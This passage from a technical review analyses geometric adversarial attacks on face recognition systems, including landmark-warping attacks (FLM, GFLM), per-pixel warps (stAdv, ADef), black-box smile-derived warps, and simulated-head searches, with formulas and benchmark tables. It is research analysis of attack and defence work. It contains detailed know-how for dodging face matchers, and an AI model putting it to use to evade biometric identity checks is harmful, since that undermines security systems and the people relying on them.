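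Using averages from several depths did not help with rescaling or with rotations of up to 20°, and the original network was more stable under rotation. Convolution repeats a filter at every position, but not at every angle or size, so a filter for vertical edges responds less strongly to a tilted edge wherever the edge is. Averaging over positions cannot correct this. A small rotation also causes aliasing because it moves different parts of the picture by different amounts.

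### What carries over to faces

Face networks use the same components, so the same mechanisms apply to them. ArcFace also ends in a fully connected layer, and its tight crop puts the edges of the face close to the image border. The percentages do not apply to face networks, because they come from object classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches on photographs far more varied than aligned faces.

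Training on aligned faces can make a network more or less sensitive to small movements. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) trained small networks on equally large sets of handwritten digits, either all centred or partly shifted. The networks trained on shifted digits were much less sensitive to movement, and the choice of training set mattered more than the number and type of layers. A face network trained on aligned crops is more like the networks trained only on centred digits. However, an aligned face closely resembles the training pictures, and Azulay and Weiss found little sensitivity in such cases. Landmark errors also add some variation to the training set. A face network will therefore probably tolerate small alignment errors on clear photographs but fail when the framing is unfamiliar or the picture is poor.

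Large changes in framing cause face networks to fail. *CASIA-Face-Africa* (2021), which tested these networks on a new collection of African faces, reports that ArcFace-type models failed almost completely without alignment and had relatively low error rates with it.

*ARoFace* (Ebrahimi Saadabadi, Rahimi Malakshan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of the effect of small movements. The researchers applied small random shifts, rotations and rescalings to already aligned crops. Networks trained with ArcFace and with AdaFace, a later method, still performed well on high-quality photographs. On IJB-C, which mixes good and poor photographs, the share of same-person comparisons they accepted fell as follows.

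| False-accept rate | ArcFace, aligned | ArcFace, moved | AdaFace, aligned | AdaFace, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.54% | 91.11% | 98.89% | 88.14% |
| 0.1% | 97.88% | 85.53% | 98.14% | 57.69% |
| 0.01% | 96.81% | 68.89% | 97.09% | 19.12% |
| 0.001% | 95.31% | 16.17% | 95.33% | 2.16% |

These movements were random, so deliberately chosen ones could do more damage. The experiment applied all three kinds of movement together, so it doesn't show which one caused the drop. Benchmarks like this one also normally set the threshold from the scores being tested, so part of the drop may come from higher scores between different people, which raise the threshold.

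### How far the score is from the threshold

ArcFace can lose 7 points at one false-accept rate and 79 at another from the same movement, because a changed embedding changes the match decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. A stricter false-accept rate means a higher threshold, which leaves more same-person pairs just above it.

The margin is easiest to measure as an angle. Parlayıcı and colleagues found a threshold of 0.179 for IR152, which corresponds to 79.7° between two embeddings. A pair of photographs of the same person that scores 0.60, an angle of 53.1°, would be 26.6° inside the threshold. Another such pair that scores 0.20, an angle of 78.5°, would be only 1.2° inside it.

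If a small movement turns one embedding in each pair by 5°, the angle between the two embeddings grows by at most 5°. In the worst case, the first pair's score falls from 0.60 to 0.53, which is still a match, and the second pair's score falls from 0.20 to 0.11, which is a rejection. For impersonation, a 5° turn cannot make two strangers who score 0 match, because they are 10.3° short of the threshold.

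If the embedding instead turned by 5° in a random direction among its 512 dimensions, the second score would typically change by only about 0.004, and the pair would still match. But real movements may not be random. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* reports a shared change in match scores, which suggests that poor framing may push many embeddings the same way.

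An attacker who moves the whole image can adjust only four parameters, compared with 37,632 values for pixel noise on a 112×112 colour crop. Very small movements can therefore push the embedding only in combinations of four directions. This makes a whole-image attack most likely to succeed on pairs that already score close to the threshold, such as those with a blurred or poorly lit photograph.

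## Moving the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw

An attacker who moves individual features can adjust many more than four parameters, and alignment cannot fully undo the changes because they alter the face's proportions. Dabouei and colleagues presented two such attacks in 2018 and published them at a conference in 2019. Fast landmark manipulation (FLM) moves each landmark separately, while the grouped version (GFLM) moves whole features such as the nose or mouth.

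Both are white-box dodging attacks on a closed-set classifier, so they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong name. With 10,575 people on the list, 10,574 answers count as a success. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, note that this makes dodging easier than impersonation.

### From 68 landmarks to a warped picture

The attacks first use a landmark detector from the software library Dlib to mark 68 points on the face: 17 along the jaw, 11 on each eye and its eyebrow, 9 on the nose and 20 on the mouth. Each landmark gets a horizontal and a vertical displacement, so the displacement field has 136 numbers.

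The pixels between the landmarks have to move too, and a thin plate spline determines how far. Suppose a thin metal sheet, which gives the spline its name, is pinned at each landmark at a height equal to that landmark's horizontal displacement. The sheet bends as little as possible, and its height at any other point gives the horizontal displacement there. A second sheet gives the vertical displacements.

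As a formula, the horizontal displacement at a point (u, v) is

d(u, v) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ wᵢ rᵢ² ln rᵢ

where rᵢ is the distance from the point to landmark i. The first term shifts the whole picture, the next two stretch or skew it, and the sum adds local bending. The coefficients must reproduce every landmark's displacement exactly. The weights must also satisfy Σwᵢ = 0, Σwᵢuᵢ = 0 and Σwᵢvᵢ = 0, which keeps the bending separate from the overall shift and stretch. For k landmarks, this gives k + 3 linear equations with k + 3 unknowns in each direction. With 68 landmarks, the warp has 142 parameters in total.

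Moving one landmark can also shift parts of the image outside the feature it belongs to. Suppose a landmark has four others around it, 10 pixels above, below, left and right. If the middle landmark moves by 2 pixels and the others stay fixed, a point halfway between the middle landmark and a fixed one moves by 1.2 pixels. A point 10 pixels beyond a fixed landmark moves by 1.3 pixels in the opposite direction. On a real face, the neighbouring landmarks hold most of the surroundings in place, but Dlib marks nothing above the eyebrows, so there are no landmarks on the forehead or hair to stop the spline from moving them.

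Bilinear interpolation then computes the pixel values, which change smoothly as the landmarks move. An attacker with access to the network can therefore calculate how a tiny movement of any landmark would change the classifier's output.

### Choosing the displacements

The classifier computes a score g for each person on its list and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the right person, c, is

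p = exp(g_c) / Σ exp(g_n)

with the sum running over everyone on the list. The attack looks for displacements that make the following quantity as large as possible:

L = −ln p − λ · (1/k) Σ (Δuᵢ² + Δvᵢ²)

The first part grows as the right person becomes less probable. The second part penalizes the average squared displacement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. FLM uses λ = 100, with coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the picture.

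FaceNet's input pictures are 160 pixels wide, so 2 pixels are 0.025 in these coordinates. If every landmark moves 2 pixels sideways and 2 pixels up or down, the penalty is 100 × (0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.125. This hardly matters, because lowering p from 90% to 1% raises −ln p by 4.5. If every landmark moves 10 pixels in each direction, the penalty is 3.1, which cancels most of the gain.

To find the displacements f, the attack repeats one simple step:

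f ← f + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives the slope of L for each landmark coordinate. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. If L rises steeply when a landmark moves right and slightly when it moves up, the landmark moves ε to the right and ε up. Pixel-noise attacks use the same rule to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

The rule is fast, but it moves landmarks that barely affect the output as far as those that matter most. It can also move neighbouring landmarks in opposite directions, and Dabouei and colleagues acknowledge that several such steps can severely distort a face. The penalty limits the distortion but weakens the attack, so they developed the grouped version to avoid this trade-off.

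### Shifting and rescaling whole features

In the grouped attack, a region of the face can only shift and change size. A landmark at position p goes to

α(p − p̄) + β

where p̄ is the average position of the region's landmarks, α the rescaling factor and β the new centre. The formula applies separately to the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so a mouth can become wider without becoming taller.

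The attack first calculates a displacement f for each landmark, as before. It then finds the shift and rescaling that come closest to these displacements, by minimizing the sum of squared differences. The solution is

α = Σ(p − p̄)(p + f) / Σ(p − p̄)²
β = p̄ + the average of f

Suppose a region has three landmarks with horizontal positions 40, 50 and 60, and the gradient step gives displacements of −1, 0 and +2. The average position is 50, so the landmarks lie at −10, 0 and 10 from the centre, and the step would move them to 39, 50 and 62. This gives α = (−390 + 0 + 620) / 200 = 1.15 and β = 50 + 1/3 = 50.33, so the region grows by 15% and its centre moves a third of a pixel to the right. The landmarks end up at 38.83, 50.33 and 61.83, all within about a third of a pixel of where the step would have put them.

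When landmarks in a region would move in different directions, their movements largely cancel. If 14 of the mouth's 20 landmarks would move right by ε and 6 would move left by ε, the mouth shifts right by only 0.4ε. A grouped step therefore usually moves a feature less than an ungrouped step moves each landmark.

Dabouei and colleagues leave out rotation because they consider a face with a rotated mouth or nose unnatural. The fit removes any rotation in the gradient step. For example, if the step raises one corner of the mouth by 2 pixels and lowers the other by 2 pixels, the average displacement is zero, so the mouth doesn't move. Its height doesn't change either if both corners are level with its centre. Leaving out rotation is debatable for small angles, since a lopsided smile also tilts the mouth.

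With five regions, the attack has 20 free parameters, because each region has two shifts and two rescaling factors. The researchers also give both eyes the same size and vertical position, which leaves 17. Their formulas refer to seven regions, but they list only five (jaw, right eye and eyebrow, left eye and eyebrow, nose, mouth). Seven would fit a version that separates the eyebrows from the eyes.

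They set no limit on displacement for the grouped attack because they expect that moving only whole features will keep the face natural enough. The two attacks therefore differ in the size as well as the shape of the movements they allow, which matters when comparing their results.

### Changing eight proportions

The researchers also tested how a classifier responds when facial proportions change without any attack. They used CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and selected the faces that the classifier identified correctly. They varied eight properties one at a time: the distance between the eyes, the height of the eyes, the sideways positions of the nose and mouth, and the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes. The eyebrows moved with the eyes. For each change, they averaged the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct person over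 everyone in the collection.

For all eight properties, the average was highest at about the original value. Dabouei and colleagues conclude that facial geometry is highly informative about identity and that the classifier's response is linear around the original geometry. They use this linearity to justify the signed gradient step.

A peak at the original geometry is evidence that the average response, at least, is not linear, because a straight line has no peak. If every face had a smooth curve that peaked exactly at the original geometry, the gradient there would be zero and the attack would have no direction for its first step.

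However, individual faces may differ from the average. Suppose the probability for one face would be highest with the eyes half a pixel above their actual position, and for another with the eyes half a pixel below it. If the two curves have the same rounded shape, their average can peak exactly at the actual position, even though each curve slopes there. The attack needs only the direction of this slope and recalculates the gradient after every step, so the direction has to stay the same only over the length of one step. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the attack's success is not evidence that the response is linear over a wider range. Measuring the slope for individual faces at several distances from the original geometry would test that, but the paper does not report such measurements.

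The location of the peak also has other possible explanations. The experiment used only correctly named faces, which left out those that a small change would have helped. The photographs came from the collection used to train the classifier, and the paper mentions no separate test photographs. A classifier can fit its training pictures so closely that almost any change lowers the probability. A warp also stretches the skin texture and blurs fine detail, so a lower probability does not prove that the network responds to the distances between features.

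Dabouei and colleagues wrote in the preprint's conclusion that landmark positions contain "the most discriminative information" needed to identify a person. In the conference version, they changed this to "highly discriminative information", which is closer to what they measured, since they did not compare geometry with skin texture or any other cue.

### Results by region

In their main experiment, Dabouei and colleagues attacked a classifier built on FaceNet and trained on CASIA-WebFace. They ran both attacks on each region alone and then on the whole face. The table shows how often the classifier gave a wrong name and how many steps the attacks took on average.

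| Region moved | FLM success | FLM steps | GFLM success | GFLM steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 61.92% | 9.6 | 79.45% | 21.1 |
| Eyes | 55.59% | 11.5 | 83.06% | 18.6 |
| Nose | 82.50% | 8.8 | 89.37% | 10.7 |
| Mouth | 49.27% | 10.4 | 77.13% | 20.2 |
| Jaw | 12.54% | 8.7 | 49.26% | 37.6 |
| All regions | 99.86% | 2.8 | 99.96% | 5.2 |

With all regions free to move, both attacks almost always succeeded. FLM took 0.13 seconds per picture and GFLM 0.25 seconds. Both landmark attacks took about 0.05 seconds per step, but GFLM needed more steps. The earlier attack stAdv, which moves every pixel separately, succeeded 99.18% of the time but took 27 seconds. FLM was about 200 times faster than stAdv, partly because stAdv used a slower optimization method.

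The nose was the most vulnerable region in both versions, although it has the fewest landmarks of the five groups. The jaw, with 17 landmarks, was the least vulnerable. The number of points an attacker can move therefore does not reliably predict the damage. One possible reason for the jaw's result, which the experiment did not test, is that its outline changes with the angle of the head and often borders hair or clothing, so a network may learn to rely on it less.

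Each individual region was more vulnerable to the grouped attack, GFLM, even though grouping restricts the shapes the attack can produce. GFLM had no displacement penalty and took more steps, more than four times as many for the jaw, so its higher success may come entirely from larger movements. Running both versions with the same penalty would have separated the effect of grouping from the effect of larger movements.

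The size of the movements is also unknown because the paper doesn't give the step length ε. An average of 2.8 steps could mean a fraction of a pixel or several pixels. The paper also doesn't give the number of steps an attack could take before it counted as a failure. Its success rates are therefore hard to compare with the alignment errors of 1 or 2 pixels discussed earlier.

After the attack, the classifier assigned the right person an average probability of 0.7% for FLM on all regions and 1.2% for GFLM. These averages probably cover only the successful attacks. The paper reports an average of 1.8% for FLM on the jaw, which would be surprisingly low if it included the 87% of pictures that the classifier still identified correctly.

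A probability this low is not necessarily a decisive failure, because it depends only on the differences between the classifier's scores. If a wrong name scores 5 higher than the right one, the right person's probability is at most 0.7%, no matter how similar the person's photographs remain in the network's embedding.

### Training on pixel noise

Adversarial training is a common defence in which developers attack the training pictures and teach the network to classify the altered pictures correctly. Dabouei and colleagues tested three versions, all based on pixel noise. FGSM training uses the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the noise in a single step. Ensemble training also uses noise calculated on other networks, and PGD training refines the noise over many small steps. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded after each kind of training.

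| Attack | After FGSM training | After ensemble training | After PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM noise | 19.12% | 16.27% | 18.95% |
| stAdv | 36.96% | 33.80% | 39.15% |
| FLM | 54.79% | 53.59% | 55.65% |
| GFLM | 62.03% | 61.84% | 67.43% |

The researchers describe their attacks as extremely robust against these defences. The attacks still succeeded in 54% to 67% of cases, far more often than the noise attacks. But they had almost always worked before the training, which stopped between a third and nearly half of them even though it included no pictures with moved features.

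The comparison with noise is also uneven. FGSM takes one step, while the landmark attacks take as many as necessary, and the classifier had been trained specifically on noise. A multi-step noise attack would have been a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't report how accurately the retrained classifiers recognised unaltered faces, so it is unclear whether retraining reduced that accuracy.

GFLM did better than FLM against all three defences. The researchers attribute this to GFLM preserving the natural structure of the face, but its lack of a displacement penalty could explain the result equally well. None of the defences involved training on faces with moved features, so the results don't show how well a network could learn to resist such movements.

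### Tests on real matchers

All these results come from closed-set classifiers, but the altered enrollment photographs that Dabouei and colleagues have in mind would have to fool a matcher that uses a threshold.

Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, ran the grouped attack (GFLM) in this setting as a comparison for their own method, a network that generates noise on important parts of the face. They altered photographs from LFW and compared each one with the other photographs of the same person, making 484,514 comparisons. They then counted the scores below a threshold set for a false-accept rate of 0.1%. They tested three public networks and two commercial matchers.

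| Matcher | GFLM | FGSM noise | AdvFaces noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 23.34% | 99.96% | 99.67% |
| SphereFace | 29.49% | 98.71% | 97.22% |
| ArcFace | 3.43% | 35.30% | 64.53% |
| Commercial matcher A | 8.89% | 32.48% | 82.98% |
| Commercial matcher B | 5.05% | 18.75% | 60.71% |

The attack almost always fooled a FaceNet classifier, but it succeeded on fewer than one in four FaceNet comparisons and on 3.43% of ArcFace comparisons. These figures slightly overstate its effect because they include photographs that would not have matched even without an attack.

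Deb and colleagues conclude that modern matchers are robust to this kind of deformation, but their test doesn't establish that. GFLM needs a classifier's probabilities, so they trained a classifier on the people in LFW and attacked that. They didn't design the attack to lower a match score, and for ArcFace and the commercial matchers, it also had no access to the network being tested. The low figures show that a warp that fools a classifier seldom also fools a matcher, but the test didn't measure how well a warp designed to lower ArcFace's score would do.

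Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) came closer to testing this in *FaceGuard*, which compared six attacks using a test set designed to evade ArcFace. Without an attack, ArcFace accepted 99.82% of same-person comparisons in LFW at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. With GFLM, it accepted 68.03%. The noise attacks lowered the accepted share much further, PGD to 4.91% and AdvFaces to 0.17%.

Besides having a different target, *FaceGuard* used a higher threshold for ArcFace than *AdvFaces* did (0.36 against 0.28), which makes dodging easier. The warped faces in *FaceGuard* also differed more from the originals. Their structural similarity, a score based on pixel patterns that is 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.55, compared with 0.82 in *AdvFaces*. The rise from 3.43% to 32% may therefore come from the better target, the larger distortion, the stricter threshold or a combination of these.

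*FaceGuard* also casts doubt on whether training on pixel noise helps matchers. When the researchers retrained ArcFace this way, the share of same-person comparisons it accepted fell from 34.27% to 11.23% under attack, averaged over all six attacks, and from 99.82% to 96.42% on unaltered photographs. The training did not protect the matcher overall, but the paper doesn't report GFLM separately, and results for that attack may differ from the average.

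*AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) gives the same GFLM figures as *AdvFaces*, so it is not an independent replication. It adds an example of a warped face that scores 0.33 against the original on ArcFace, and presents this as a successful attack because the score is below a threshold of 0.36. But its main comparison uses a threshold of 0.28 for the same network and false-accept rate, and at that threshold the two pictures still match.

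### What alignment would leave

None of the GFLM results above comes from a reported test in which the system located the landmarks again after the warp and realigned the face, as a real matcher would with any photograph. The least-squares fit described earlier gives an idea of the effect of realignment, which depends strongly on which feature is moved.

Suppose an attack moves the nose tip 2 pixels sideways on a face that fits the ArcFace template exactly, and the detector marks the new position correctly. The nose tip lies almost exactly at the average position of the five landmarks, so alignment barely rotates or rescales the crop and only shifts it back by 0.4 pixels. The nose tip ends up 1.6 pixels from its template position, and the other four landmarks end up 0.4 pixels from theirs.

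If the attack instead raises both eyes by 2 pixels, the landmarks span a greater height, so the alignment step shrinks the face by 3% and lowers it by 0.8 pixels. Each eye is then only about 0.8 pixels from its template position, but the nose tip is also about 0.8 pixels out of place. The changed proportions remain, but they are spread over the whole face. None of the five landmarks lies on the jaw or eyebrows, so moving these doesn't affect the alignment, and the full movement reaches the network.

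Realignment would therefore change an attack on the eyes more than one on the nose, though the change would not necessarily help the matcher. An attacker could include the alignment step in the gradient calculation, as Parlayıcı and colleagues did for pixel noise, and look for movements that work after realignment has shifted and shrunk the crop.

The attacks also require the network's parameters, which Kilany and Mahfouz say may be unavailable in practice because developers usually keep them private. It is unclear how noticeable the successful warps were, because Dabouei and colleagues report no test in which people judged them.

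A brief search found no tests of either attack on matchers newer than those in the table, and no version that rotates individual features. Adding rotation would be simple, since the fit would need only one more number per region, the angle, and the thin plate spline could produce the warp without modification.

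## Warping every pixel, and attacking without access to the model

The landmark attacks move 68 points, and a spline interpolates the movement of the pixels between them. stAdv, which Dabouei and colleagues used for comparison, needs no landmarks because it gives every pixel its own displacement. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues developed it in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) on handwritten digits and photographs of objects, with full access to the networks.

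### A displacement for every pixel

For each pixel of the new picture, the displacement (Δu, Δv) points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its value. Bilinear interpolation supplies the values between pixels. The attacker picks a wrong class and minimizes

A + τP

where A is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the chosen class, or zero once the chosen class leads. P penalizes neighbouring pixels that move differently:

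P = Σᵢ Σⱼ √((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)² + (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)²)

Here i runs over all pixels and j over the neighbours of pixel i, so every neighbouring pair counts twice. The constant τ, usually 0.05, sets the weight of the penalty.

A grid of 3×3 pixels has 12 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. The table gives the penalty for five ways of moving it.

| Movement | P |
|---|---|
| All nine pixels move 1 pixel to the right | 0 |
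| Only the centre pixel moves 1 pixel to the right | 8 |
| The top row moves 1 pixel right, the bottom row 1 pixel left | 12 |
| Only the right-hand column moves 1 pixel to the right | 6 |
| The three columns move 0, ½ and 1 pixel to the right | 6 |

P is zero for a uniform shift of any size, because neighbouring pixels move together. Pulling one pixel away from its neighbours or tearing the rows apart gives a high P. The last two movements have the same P, although one opens a sudden gap and the other stretches the grid evenly. They match because P adds up the differences between neighbours without squaring them. Squaring the differences would give 6 for the gap and 3 for the even stretch.

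On a face, the penalty would therefore be about five times higher for tilting the whole picture slightly than for cutting out the mouth and moving it. Rotating a 112×112 crop by 1° moves every pair of neighbours apart by 0.0175 pixels. There are 24,864 pairs, each counted twice, so P is about 868 and τP about 43. Sliding a 30×12 pixel block around the mouth 1 pixel sideways separates only the 84 pairs along its border, which gives τP = 8.4. An stAdv attack on a face would probably favour local movements or uniform shifts. Alignment can undo uniform shifts but cannot fully undo local movements.

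Xiao and colleagues found the displacements with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method. It uses the slopes at recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, calculates a direction from that estimate, and shortens the step until the total falls enough.

The displacements it found were largest along edges. Moving a pixel within an area of even brightness changes nothing, so an attack gains most where brightness changes sharply. On a face, that would be around the eyelids, nostrils and lips.

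stAdv made the networks choose the intended wrong class in at least 99.95% of attempts on digits and 98.84% on small colour photographs. Against networks trained on pixel noise, it still succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while two noise attacks never exceeded 23%. The paper lists average displacements without giving a unit, so it is unclear how far the pixels moved.

### Building the warp in small steps

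Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, also displace every pixel but have no penalty to balance. Their method starts from the gap g between the score of a wrong class and the score of the right one, which is negative as long as the classifier is correct. For each displacement coordinate, it calculates the slope Dᵢ, which is how fast the gap closes as that coordinate grows. It then moves each coordinate by

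−g Dᵢ / Σ Dⱼ²

If the slopes stayed constant, this would be the smallest movement, measured by the sum of its squared coordinates, that brings the gap to zero. Suppose g is −2 and there are only three coordinates, with slopes 3, 1 and 0. The squared slopes add up to 10, so the coordinates move by 0.6, 0.2 and 0 pixels, and the gap closes by 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. The signed step in the landmark attacks would move the first two coordinates equally far.

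The slopes change as the image deforms, so ADef repeats the calculation until the classifier gives a wrong answer, which takes about four rounds on ImageNet photographs. In each round it also blurs the displacement field so that neighbouring pixels move alike. Alaifari and colleagues varied the width of this blur in an attack on Inception-v3, an object classifier that takes pictures 299 pixels wide. They counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels.

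| Width of the blur (standard deviation, pixels) | Success | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 99.12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 |

The averages include only successful attacks. As the field became smoother, pixels had to move further and the attack worked less often, so part of the attack's strength comes from fine detail in the field.

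A very uneven warp is close to pixel noise, because an attacker who can move every pixel independently can set each one's brightness almost freely within the range of nearby pixels. Alignment would probably weaken such a warp, as it weakened fine noise in Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests. A smooth warp should survive alignment better, but it is harder to make effective.

Alaifari and colleagues also retrained two digit classifiers. When the classifiers were trained on pixel noise, ADef succeeded in 6.67% of cases against the first and 20.35% against the second, but when they were trained on ADef's own deformations, it succeeded in 54.16% and 45.07%. The researchers call for similar tests on ImageNet before drawing firm conclusions. stAdv succeeded in 28.13% of cases against a noise-trained network with the same layers as the second classifier.

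### Counting the free parameters

The attacks differ enormously in how many numbers the attacker can choose. These are the counts for a 112×112 colour crop.

| Attack | What the attacker chooses | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image movement | One rotation, one scale, two shifts | 4 |
| GFLM | Shifts and sizes of five features, with the eyes linked | 17 |
| FLM | Two displacements for each of 68 landmarks | 136 |
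| stAdv and ADef | Two displacements for each pixel | 25,088 |
| Pixel noise | Three colour values for each pixel | 37,632 |

A per-pixel field can reproduce any movement in the first three rows, so under the same limits, the best per-pixel warp is at least as strong as the best landmark warp. FLM slightly outperformed stAdv in Dabouei and colleagues' test even though stAdv could choose from more movements, so the difference must have come from the penalties or the search.

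The number of parameters matters more when the attacker cannot calculate gradients. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradients by changing one parameter at a time and resubmitting the picture. Each step takes 5 submissions for a whole-image movement, 137 for FLM and 25,089 for a per-pixel warp.

An attacker can reduce this computation by moving fewer pixels or by reusing one displacement field. *SSTA* (2023) applies the field only within a mask that covers the most salient region. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) looks for a single field that works on many pictures. Both still optimize the field with gradients, so an attacker without access to the model would have to build it using a substitute model.

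### Learning warps from smiles

In *Amora*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) built face warps using only the target model's outputs. They tested the warps for dodging against two classifiers from the VGG-Face family, one based on VGG16 and the other on ResNet50.

The researchers began with frontal or nearly frontal photographs of 182 people and used an image generator to make each person smile by varying amounts, which gave 18,200 pictures. A second network, FlowNet2, estimated how far each pixel had moved between two pictures. The researchers then submitted the smiling faces to the target classifier. They kept a face's displacement field if the classifier gave the wrong name or gave the right name a confidence below 0.6. This left about 10,000 fields for each classifier.

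They then joined each face and its displacement field into one long list of numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds a small set of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the data well. Each pattern has a face part and a matching displacement part. For a new face, the attacker finds the weights that best rebuild it from the face parts, then applies the same weights to the displacement parts. This gives a field suited to that face, which the attacker can strengthen or weaken by a single factor. This last step needs no gradients, but gathering the examples takes thousands of submissions, which a limit on attempts would prevent.

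The table shows how the attack's success grew with the size of the field, measured by its ℓ2 norm. The typical displacements assume pictures 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these networks. The last column comes from a separate verification test, in which a ResNet50 was trained on 500 people and tested on others. It shows the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Without an attack, that share was 93.38%.

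| Size of field | Typical displacement (pixels) | VGG16 classifier fooled | ResNet50 classifier fooled | ResNet50 matcher, pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 34% | 1% | 93.26% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 50% | 8% | 92.88% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 52% | 16% | 90.43% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 61% | 37% | 79.01% |
| 600 | 2.7 | 61% | 60% | 64.49% |

A displacement of 0.04 pixels is unlikely to explain a success rate of 34%. VGG16 probably named about a third of the faces wrongly, or with low confidence, before any attack. Its vulnerability in the classification test is therefore weak evidence of the warp's effect. In the verification test, VGG16 was the more robust network. Its share of accepted pairs fell 12 points at the largest warp size, from 94.69% to 82.66%, while ResNet50's fell 29 points.

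Small warps did almost no harm to the matcher. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, even fell from 1.52% to 1.30% at a field size of 110. Wang and colleagues drew a separate error curve for each field size, so the threshold may have changed with the attack, whereas a deployed matcher would keep its threshold fixed.

Some of the damage may reflect the networks' difficulty with smiles, since they had trained on at most 2,000 people. As a control, the researchers moved pixels by random amounts, using what are called random fields. When they measured closeness to the original picture by structural similarity, the learned warps did better among the closest pictures, with 37% success above a similarity of 0.95, against 5% or less for the random fields. When they instead used the cosine between the two pictures' pixel values, one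 of the random fields did slightly better in the closest range, with 44% success against 42%.

Wang and colleagues also report that 89% to 94% of attacks transferred between VGG16 and ResNet50. That is hard to reconcile with the results of attacking each model directly. At a size of 200, 52% of faces fooled VGG16 and 16% fooled ResNet50. If both models had received the same faces, at most about 31% of those that fooled VGG16 could also have fooled ResNet50. The two rates are close enough to allow transfer of around 90% in both directions only at the largest size.

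### Searching simulated heads

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) rendered artificial heads instead of altering photographs. They made two pictures of each head, one from the front and one turned, and looked for heads that a matcher would fail to recognise across the pair. This is a false rejection, as in dodging, but they could search over people as well as poses.

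The larger experiment varied 62 numbers: 30 for the shape of the head, 30 for skin texture, and two for large head movements, turning it sideways by up to 90° and tilting it up or down by up to 22.5°. The simulator could also move the camera, but the reported searches kept its position fixed.

The search needs only match scores. It draws a set of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, renders the head, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards the numbers that gave lower scores. Each run ended when a score fell below the threshold or after 200 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded, and how many failures occurred among 1,000 heads drawn at random from a wide bell-shaped distribution. The last column gives the chance, calculated from these failures, that 200 such random draws would include at least one failure.

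| Matcher | Threshold | Search succeeded | Failures in 1,000 random heads | Chance of a failure in 200 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet50 | 0.298 | 51% | 7 | 75% |
| CosFace, ResNet50 | 0.237 | 43% | 4 | 55% |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet50 | 0.292 | 66% | 23 | 99% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0.294 | 42% | 2 | 33% |

For the first matcher, Ruiz and colleagues compare accuracy of 49% under search with 99.3% under random sampling, but the first figure is measured over whole runs and the second over single pictures. Given 200 attempts, random sampling would probably have found a failure more often than the search did on three of the four matchers. However, this estimate is based on small counts of random failures, and about a third of the random values would have fallen outside the search's limits unless the researchers clipped them. Uniform sampling within those limits found only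 one failure in 1,000 for the first matcher.

The experiment shows that matchers with about 99% accuracy on LFW fail on some plausible combinations of face and pose. To check whether weaknesses in simulation correspond to real ones, the researchers trained two networks without photographs of heads turned far to one side. On simulated heads in full profile to the side missing from their training, the two networks' match scores were 0.18 and 0.16 lower than those of a normally trained network.

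An attacker can also turn their head in front of a camera, and alignment cannot cancel the turn. If the tip of the nose is 20 pixels in front of the eyes at the scale of the crop, a 5° turn moves it 20 × sin 5° = 1.7 pixels sideways relative to the eyes, nearly as far as in the earlier example of a displaced nose. But training photographs contain many such turns, so a matcher is likely to be less affected by this movement than by an artificial one.

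### Alignment, cameras and the 2025 challenge

Wang and colleagues describe no step in which the matcher locates and aligns the face again after the warp. This may not matter much for a smile. If both mouth corners of a face that fits the ArcFace template move 2 pixels outward and 2 pixels up, realignment moves the face down in the crop by about 0.8 pixels and enlarges it by 0.4%. The mouth corners end up 2.4 pixels from their usual places, compared with 2.8 without realignment, and the eyes end up 0.7 pixels too low.

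They suggest that an attacker could use an expression filter against face authentication on a phone, or optics that bend light before it reaches the camera, but they tested neither and made all their warps digitally.

The main robustness tests for face matchers have concentrated on changes to pixel values. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared 15 models using only additive noise, applied to already aligned face crops. They found that attacks transferred best between models with similar architectures. If warps behave the same way, a convincing test of transfer would need matchers with very different architectures.

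The 2025 challenge at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics included no warps either. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave participants pictures altered by ten attacks and tested their systems on four, two of them the same as or closely related to training attacks. All of these attacks change pixel values. One of the ten, DI2-FGSM, randomly resizes and pads the picture while calculating the noise, but only to help the noise transfer. The organisers built the gradient-based attacks on an ArcFace model and tried them on the submitted matchers without access to their gradients.

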